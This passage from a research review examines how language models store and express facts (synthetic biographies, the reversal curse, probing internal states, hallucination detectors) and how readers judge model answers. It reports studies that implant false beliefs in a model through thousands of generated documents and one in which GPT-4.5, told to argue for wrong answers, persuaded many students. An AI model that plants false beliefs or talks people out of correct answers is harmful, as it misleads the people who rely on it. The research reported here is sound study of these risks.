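Some of this may be due to the scoring. Bai and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 turn the free text into triples, then counted a triple as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a triple in the knowledge base. This kind of matching can be very lenient. In the error-correction task on ConceptNet, the model OPT scored 93% by embedding similarity although its answers had practically no words in common with the right ones. For free facts on YAGO, the tiny model Ada had a precision of 76%, which is hard to believe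 when GPT-3.5-turbo had 77%.

The knowledge base can also make the scoring too strict. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 19 statements about Mike Judge, an American animator and film director. YAGO matched 9 of them, a precision of 47%. People judged 8 of the other 10 correct, which raises precision to 89%. For example, YAGO lacks the fact that Judge created *Beavis and Butt-Head*, probably his best-known work. The model's recall is also lower because it did not mention Judge's gender, which YAGO lists.

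Asking for triples instead of text raised GPT-3.5-turbo's precision on YAGO from 77% to 91% but lowered its recall from 58% to 37%. Precision also rose and recall fell for text-davinci-003. Bai and colleagues explain that the models produced only a few high-confidence triples. Triples may therefore make a model look more accurate but less knowledgeable than its prose would, unless the prompt also asks for long lists.

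### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

With a commercial model, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model learned a correct answer about a person from an article or from a similar question in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by inventing 100,000 people and training small models only on their biographies. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and worked for Meta.

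After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people to teach them the question format. Then they asked the models about the other half. The training data had included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

| Biographies of each person in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
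| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. When given the text up to a fact, they predicted its first token more than 99% of the time. Yet they could hardly answer questions about the same facts, and using a model five times larger or training for many more passes over the text did not solve the problem. Birth dates were a partial exception, with 33% of questions answered correctly, because the birth date always came directly after the name.

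To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the company's name, where it almost always succeeded. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, as if being born on October 2, 1996 and attending MIT implied working for Meta. With five varied biographies per person, the model linked the employer to the person's name instead, and a classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly before the text had given any of the six facts.

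Free text may bring out facts that direct questions miss. A model that starts a biography in the familiar way writes the birth date, then the birthplace, and so on, and each sentence supplies the context it needs for the next. By the time it reaches the employer, it has recreated the passage it memorised. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" provides only the name as context.

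Real models have an advantage over these small ones because their training data describes many people in many ways. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Seeing some people described in different ways apparently taught the model to link facts to names in general. The added biographies had to be similar in form, though, as ordinary books and Wikipedia articles did not have this effect. Mixing questions into the training from the start also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy even with one biography per person.

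*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies, partly because no fact in them follows from another, so a model can't reach a right answer by reasoning. It also treats varied wording as essential for a model to acquire knowledge and not just memorise text.

In much larger models, the wording of a question seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and questions in more natural language, and found no significant difference. The popularity of the subject mattered far more. Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages in their original context, and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But when it answered questions about those facts without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.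 This fits the synthetic biography results if the training data states obscure facts in fewer ways, although page views are only a rough guide to that.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that, unlike a person, a language model that learns a fact stated in one order doesn't also learn it in the reverse order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 different wordings. For facts that gave the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

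For facts with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. In reverse, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so the probabilities showed no trace of the fact either. Unlike in the synthetic biographies, varying the wording made no difference, because every version kept the name and the description in the same order.

The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked for a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time. This gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. These results are weaker evidence than those from invented facts, because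 nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order the real facts appeared in the training data. GPT-4 might also have been trained not to disclose information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, so models don't lack the logic to do it. A model that has just written that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can name her son in the next sentence. A long text can therefore contain both directions of a fact even if the model could have recalled only one from its weights.

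The cause appears to be mainly how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which considerably improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare no matter how large the dataset is.

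Newer models show a much smaller gap. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the difference shrank from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models when they only had to pick the answer from a list.

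The gap also appears in large crawls. Among the 20 most common two-way relations in GPTKB v1.5, sibling triples appear in both directions most often, but still only 23% of the time, compared with 16% for spouses. Asking GPT-4.1 directly recovered only 9% of a sample of missing spouses. If that sample is typical, direct questions would raise the share for spouses only to about 24%.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* concludes that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. But GPT-4.1 may well understand that marriage is mutual and still be unable to recall whom an obscure person married. The partner in the reverse question is often someone known only for the marriage, much as Mary Lee Pfeiffer is known only for her son. The crawl may also overstate the gap, because about 112,000 of its entities have at least one alias, and a reverse triple recorded under a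 different name would look missing. The 9% comes entirely from cases where the crawl had already failed, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 74%.

### Facts that researchers have changed

Researchers can only estimate which ordinary facts a model has stored, but they can implant a false claim and see where it appears. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Believe It or Not* that most earlier work on such edits tested whether a model could recall the new claim directly or draw simple logical consequences from it. A model can pass such a test and still rely on the old fact everywhere else.

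Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news stories, and others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared three methods:

- The prompt presents the claim as true, in the most convincing of 20 versions.
- An editing program called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that, for example, the temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F instead of 350°F.
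- The model trains further on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat the claim as true.

They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and left out responses that fitted both.

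AlphaEdit did poorly on these tasks. It often changed only one aspect of a claim, so an edit could look successful on the right question while a longer text about bakeries still used 350°F. With the prompt, the model used the claim in its work but often gave it up when challenged. Training on documents worked best. Except for the most absurd claims, the model usually applied the implanted claim and defended it over four rounds of argument with another model. Variety helped, as it did with the synthetic biographies, and varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one text.

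Models sometimes rejected even a deeply implanted claim when the task changed. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when it had to find the errors in a passage. Whether this model "believes" the law depends on which task one takes as the test. Under the strict definitions of knowledge and belief that Fierro and colleagues examined, it would probably have no settled belief about gravity.

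Without precautions, the document training also made the model bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers prevented this by tagging the generated documents and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. How often a model mentions a claim without being asked about it may therefore depend on how heavily its training emphasised the subject, and is a poor measure of how firmly the model treats the claim as true.

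### How to interpret agreement and disagreement

The table assumes that the researcher has repeated each prompt several times, since a single difference between two answers may be due to chance.

| Pattern | Reasonable inference | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a fact in free text and gives it when asked | It can produce the fact in at least two contexts | Whether it recalled the fact or made the same good guess twice |
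| It gives the fact when asked but omits it from free text | The text did not call for the fact, or had no room for it | Very little, since the question has already shown that the model can produce the fact |
| It gives the fact when asked but states something else in free text | Its recall depends on the context | Whether the right answer was a guess |
| It states the fact in free text but gets the question wrong | It may have memorised a passage without linking the fact to the name | Whether the true statement was luck |
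| It answers in one direction but not in reverse | It can recall the fact from one of the two names | Whether it would recognise the other name in a list |
| It picks the answer from a list but cannot produce it | It has probably stored some link between the two | How much of the score is due to guessing or elimination |
| It gives the same wrong answer in every form | It has a stable false belief, or a stable habit of guessing | Whether it uses the error in related tasks |
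| It gives a different wrong answer each time | It is probably guessing | Whether more context would bring out the right answer |
| It repeats an implanted claim when asked but writes as if the old fact were true | The edit changed an answer without changing the related knowledge | Which of the two it would rely on in a new task |

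## Can a model's internal states tell knowledge from invention?

A model may state a true fact by a lucky guess, or leave out a fact that is in its weights. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can look for further evidence of what it knows in the numbers it computes while producing its output.

### Internal states and classifiers

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, and this list is the token's internal state. If $h_{\ell,i}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

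$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

The term $a$ comes from the attention heads and $m$ from the MLP layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into probabilities for the next token.

To test whether the states contain information about, say, truth, researchers run the model on statements that they have labelled true or false and save one state $h$ for each. They then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

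$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This simple classifier is called a linear probe. Training it changes only $w$ and $b$, and the language model stays as it was.

The usual measure of success on new statements is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUC means that the states contain information that correlates with the labels. That information could be about whether the statement is true or about how famous its subject is, and the model may not use it when it writes.

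### How facts gather at a name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-J unfinished sentences that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). When they stopped the last token from receiving information from the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

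They converted the state at the name into a ranking of the vocabulary, as the model does with its final state, to see what it contained by then. For "Iron Man", the highest-ranked words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Joe Montana, the highest-ranked words in GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback". The model had gathered all of these at the name, although completing a sentence requires at most one of them.

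Geva and colleagues measured this gathering without fixing a relation. They took the set $T$ of the 50 highest-ranked tokens for a subject $s$, and the set $A_s$ of less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The attributes rate is the share of the first set that also appears in the second:

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off a run of early MLP layers reduced it by about 88% on average, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the same position.

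The attributes rate measures association, which is weaker than knowledge of facts. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Jakarta" and "Palace", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Even "Jakarta" doesn't show whether the model has stored that he was born there, died there or governed from there. Some words would also fit any subject of the same kind, as "quarterback" fits many people besides Montana. The specific answer to a question rarely ranked near the top. When attention extracted the right answer from the name's state, that answer had ranked about 1,000th there on average.

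### Turning a state into text

An internal state can also replace the subject of an open-ended prompt. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) copies the state of a name's last token into a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about x", where it replaces the state of the "x". The model then continues the text. Because the new prompt doesn't contain the name, whatever the model writes about the entity has to start from the copied state.

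They used this method to trace how Vicuna 13B processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". Given the state from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, apparently having processed only "Wales". Given the state from layer 4 or 5, it described a royal title, and given the state from layer 6, it identified Diana and gave the years of her birth and death. Its descriptions of 200 rare entities were much less similar to Wikipedia's than its descriptions of 200 popular ones.

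Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that later layers can add information after the state is copied. Once the state identifies Diana, those layers can supply her dates as they normally would, so the dates may not have been in the state at layer 6. Someone also has to check the output, as with any generated text.

### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models store facts they do not express. By their ranking measure $K$ (the share of pairs in which a right answer outscores a wrong one), a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score $T$, which can use the states, gives a higher average than every external score $S$, which uses only output probabilities. The margin $\Delta$ has to be large enough to rule out chance:

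$$\bar{K}(T) > \max_{S} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which are all hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model being tested, and a larger model judged them against the answer in Wikidata. For 64% of the questions, the model never produced Wikidata's answer, so the researchers added it to the sampled answers.

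The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's state after it had processed a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on other questions that the model could answer, pairing its right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. If they had used every question, most of the right answers would have come from questions the model could answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it couldn't. The probe could then have learned to detect whether the model knew the topic without learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

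One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
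| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ordered every pair correctly, but its score for the best answer was below one half. Its scores were therefore useful here for comparing answers but would have been a poor guide to whether any single answer was correct. The question also contains "Volvo", so ranking answers higher if they repeat a word from the question would have worked just as well.

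The probe gave a higher $K$ than any of the three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked to check it. Someone who already has the right answer can therefore detect some of the knowledge that generation misses by asking the model to check that answer.

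For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. That figure drops to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

These cases make up roughly one in six of the questions that the model never got right. Chance can't explain that, since the lists were long; questions about spouses had about 200 different answers each. But the form of the answers might explain part of it. The right answers in the probe's training set all matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd strings. The probe may have learned to prefer names that look like Wikidata entries, and the added answers were Wikidata entries. Adding a wrong name from Wikidata that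 the model had also never generated would show how large this effect is.

If the result holds, even a thousand repetitions of an open-ended prompt can fail to elicit a fact that the weights contain. Pooling lists helps with facts that have a 5% chance of appearing, but not with facts that have a one-in-a-million chance. The evidence covers only fairly small models and four relations, and a better checking prompt might close some of the gap. The method also requires a question and its correct answer in advance, so it has the same availability bias as a fixed-relation probe.

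### Predicting accuracy from a name alone

A model's internal state can also help predict how accurate a free text will be before the model writes it. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) introduce a method called KEEN. They insert an entity's name into "This document describes ___" and take the state of the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. A linear probe then predicts either the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly or the FActScore of a biography it will write.

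For the main versions of the probe, predictions correlated with accuracy on questions at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. For biographies, the correlation was 0.66 with Vicuna 13B and up to 0.77 with Pythia 12B. Probes trained only on questions also predicted the FActScore of biographies, with a correlation of about 0.6. Direct questions and free text thus seem to draw on much of the same information encoded at the name, though SLAQ's circuit analysis suggests that the later processing partly differs.

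The probe may be detecting popularity. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of an entity's monthly Wikipedia page views, with a cap, it correlated with accuracy at 0.65 for Vicuna's biographies, practically the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN kept a lead in the other comparisons. Raw page views correlated with accuracy at only about 0.3, but a few celebrities with enormous numbers of views distort that comparison.

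A training experiment provides better evidence that the score reflects more than fame. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. On average, accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 16 points and the KEEN score by 18. The subjects were no more famous than before, so the score had responded to a change in the model. The score may still measure how much text about the name the model has processed, which usually correlates with knowledge but isn't the same thing.

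The fine-tuning also made the model's answers about other subjects less accurate, though those subjects' KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 such subjects, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%. When the researchers copied the subjects' states past most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its earlier level. The model still held the facts, but its later layers no longer extracted them. A low score on questions after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything.

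KEEN gives one number per entity, so it might predict that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it can't identify which claims are false.

### From an unfamiliar name to "I don't know"

If models can register that a subject is unfamiliar, one might expect them to express doubt about it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested this with a small model that they trained only on Classical Chinese texts, without any later training to hold conversations. They gave it 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 real ones with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. They then measured the perplexity of each sentence:

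$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. Mean perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones (2.39 times as high) and 132.8 for mixed ones. Yet the model used phrases such as "I do not know" less often in response to questions outside its training material (3.5% of responses) than to familiar ones (8.3%), apparently because court officials in the training texts often call themselves ignorant before giving a confident answer. This difference is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

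Perplexity is what Gekhman and colleagues call an external score, because it uses only output probabilities. It also rises with unusual wording. The phrase about the general Huo Qubing marching from Longxi appears 40 times in the training texts, but they never mention a campaign against the Arab Empire, which is in one of the invented events. "The art of flying" would be a surprising phrase after almost any name. So the perplexity gap probably reflects familiar phrases as well as knowledge of history. Chen and colleagues found this gap in six of eight models in three languages, but not in the two smallest Japanese ones. Expressions of doubt did not track actual knowledge in any of the eight models.

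Chat models sometimes decline to answer, and Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found part of the mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state down into a few components from a very large set. Working mainly with two sizes of Gemma 2, they asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model gave at least two facts about it correctly, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some components were active almost only at known names and others almost only at unknown ones, and the best worked for all four kinds of entity. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the known component, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown one.

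Ferrando and colleagues then changed these components while the smaller chat model was answering. When they strengthened the unknown component, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions and also refused to answer a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known component, it answered a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, that it would otherwise have declined. These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the state itself, so they don't prove that the components normally determine whether the model answers. Removing the unknown component from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence.

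The components came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to the words "I don't know", which would explain why Chen and colleagues' models had a signal but didn't express it. According to *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues also found components for known entities that affect whether a model answers or abstains.

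The signal concerns whether the model recognises a name, not which facts it has stored. A model may recognise a minor politician's name but have almost nothing stored about her career, and recognising the name could then make it more likely to invent one. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for components that predict errors when the model does answer, and the best had an AUC of 0.73 in an earlier Gemma chat model.

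### Detecting invented names as a model writes

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score each token as the model writes, so a program can flag a false name or date as soon as it appears. They collected long texts from several models, using prompts that asked for as many names, dates and other details as possible. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the texts and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

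On texts by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Adding small trainable changes to the model's own layers raised this to 0.90. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ scored 0.71. Training on short trivia answers did not reach this performance on long texts, but training on long texts also worked for short answers.

The labels are far from perfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In another test, the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the entities that were still correct. At those rates, if one entity in five is false, about 44% of the flagged entities would actually be correct.

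A more serious problem for obscure subjects is that Obeso and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a hallucination. The probe learned from labels that mark a true but undocumented name as an invention, so it may partly detect whether the web is likely to confirm a detail. The audits of free text also confuse unverifiable claims with false ones.

Probes trained on one model also detected inventions in text that other models had written. The states came from a model that was only reading the text, so the signal can't depend entirely on the writing model's uncertainty. It may come from the reading model's knowledge that a name is wrong, or from a recognisable style in invented details. Detection across models makes the method more practical, but it also makes the results weaker evidence of the writing model's knowledge.

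### New subjects and closed models

A probe that works on the kind of statement in its training set may fail on another. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* tested this by comparing 18 ways to judge claims without looking anything up. Most of the trained classifiers learned from short claims based on one set of questions. The researchers then tested them on nine datasets, including claims from long texts, claims by other models and human-written claims in 25 languages. The table gives the average AUC for some of the methods:

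| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on the average true and false states | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| INTRA, which combines the middle layers | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Asking the model | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Asking the model with search results | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The first method worked well on the rule-generated statements it was designed for, but failed on claims from long texts. With Ministral it was not far above chance. INTRA, the paper's own method, was more consistent and matched web search with Llama, but not with the other two models. On average it barely beat asking the model, but it takes much less computing time. GPT-4.1 reached 0.84 when asked directly, so using a stronger model helped more than reading a small model's states.

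INTRA performed best at every level of subject popularity, including on questions about the rarest subjects. It must therefore use more than popularity, which can't separate true claims from false ones about equally obscure subjects. But this kind of check relies on the model's own beliefs. If training has given a model a firm false belief, like those Slocum and colleagues implanted, the model's internal states may well resemble those for a true belief.

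All of these classifiers need access to a model's states, and OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, which wrote the largest of the collections described earlier. Outsiders can at most run the text through an open model and examine that model's states. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, wrote some of LLMpedia's articles, and Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for it. Researchers could use such a probe to estimate which of the unverifiable claims in those articles are invented. They would first have to retrain it on obscure claims checked by hand, because the existing labels count a claim as invented when a web search can't confirm or refute it.

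## Why do readers take fluent text for knowledge, and what helps?

Most readers of a model's article can't run a probe on the model. They have only the text, and its style is little help in judging how much the model knows.

### Why style is a poor guide

A model learns facts and style from the same training text but gets much more practice at style, so it can complete "was born in" fluently even for someone it has almost no information about. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares a language model to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis sounds. Such a doctor would know a lot of medicine and get many diagnoses right, but the wrong ones would sound the same as the right ones.

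When people write, detail is better evidence. An encyclopedia author who gives an exact date of birth has usually looked it up, and one who can't find it may write "around 1850" or leave it out. Bayes' rule shows how much such a detail is worth. If $K$ means that the writer knows the date and $D$ means that the text gives an exact one, then

$$\frac{P(K \mid D)}{P(\text{not } K \mid D)} = \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(D \mid K)}{P(D \mid \text{not } K)}$$

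Suppose an author gives an exact date 90% of the time when they know it and 3% of the time when they don't. The last factor is then 30, so an exact date is strong evidence of knowledge. For a model that writes an exact date for everyone, the factor is 1 and the date is no evidence of knowledge. The Pythia models that Srinivas and colleagues tested were close to this, nearly always giving specific answers even about invented people. Current models sometimes decline to answer, so their factor is probably above 1, but readers used to human authors may still overestimate it.

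Conversation adds more misleading cues. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, reports that people apply the habits of human conversation to computers that behave like humans, and take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence.

### How well do readers judge a model's answers?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer.

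They measured calibration by sorting the estimates into $M$ bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and comparing the average estimate in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of estimates in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. If people's estimates in a bin average 85% but only 55% of the answers are right, the error for that bin is 30 points. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their calibration error was much larger than the models' own. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident in the models.

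People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely above chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' output probabilities. Most of the information in those probabilities about which answers were right therefore did not reach people through the explanations.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about 9 words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the 9-word ones. If the same holds for biographies, readers trust longer ones more, even though Zhao and colleagues found that the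 later parts of a long biography contain a larger share of unsupported claims.

### Do explanations help readers catch errors?

Two later experiments compared several ways of presenting an answer. In the first, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from GPT-4o's responses, half of which were wrong. When answers were shown alone, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. In the second, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and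 half of the model's answers were correct. Each group had 25 people.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions** | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| **Exam problems** | | |
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 54% |
| With arguments for the answer | 75.0% | about 57% |
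| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 47% |
| With the model's full reasoning | 76.0% | about 53% |

On the factual questions, an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, though the increase was larger for right ones. Links to sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though participants opened a link only about 28% of the time. Overall, participants answered 44.5% of the questions correctly when shown only an answer, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources.

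Participants also did better when a wrong explanation contained a visible contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But fluent models rarely make such obvious mistakes, and nine of the twelve wrong explanations in the experiment contained no such contradiction.

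The figures in Palod and colleagues' study don't fully support their conclusion that only arguments on both sides really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing the model's full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and people judged correctly 60.4% of the time with either full reasoning or two-sided arguments. Each figure for wrong answers rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of ten points could be chance. Including a case against the answer may well be useful, but the experiment is too small to show that it works better than the alternatives.

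Readers in other studies were more discerning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw the model's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors and scored 72.5%, while those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. The explanations may have worked better here because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning.

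In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people rate chatbot advice on common complaints such as heartburn and rashes. Depending on the case, 62 to 87% of participants considered correct advice accurate, and only 11 to 36% considered incorrect advice accurate. A confident or tentative tone made little difference. The researchers decided which advice was correct without consulting a clinician, and they tested only 15 cases. Most people have some experience of heartburn to compare the advice with, but a reader of an article about an obscure official usually has nothing similar.

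### Does experience correct misplaced trust?

People might learn to distrust a model that is often wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students. They first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer.

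When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 95% of them in the fifth conversation if it had been right in the first four, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. Without this feedback, it persuaded 90% and 89%. The students were unsure about the fifth question, which made them easier to persuade. In a larger experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues used a question that each student had answered correctly with high confidence. Without feedback, the model talked 38% of them out of the right answer if it had always been right before and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

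The way the model's answer was presented also mattered. Across this experiment, a conversation changed 42% of students' answers, while a one-line message with the model's answer changed 17%. Students were still somewhat sensitive to whether the model was right. In the first conversation, on questions where they felt confident, they adopted the model's answer in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

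These figures measure how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade, and ordinary errors in an article may do less harm. The finding about feedback probably applies more widely, because someone who reads an article about a minor composer rarely finds out later which of its dates were wrong.

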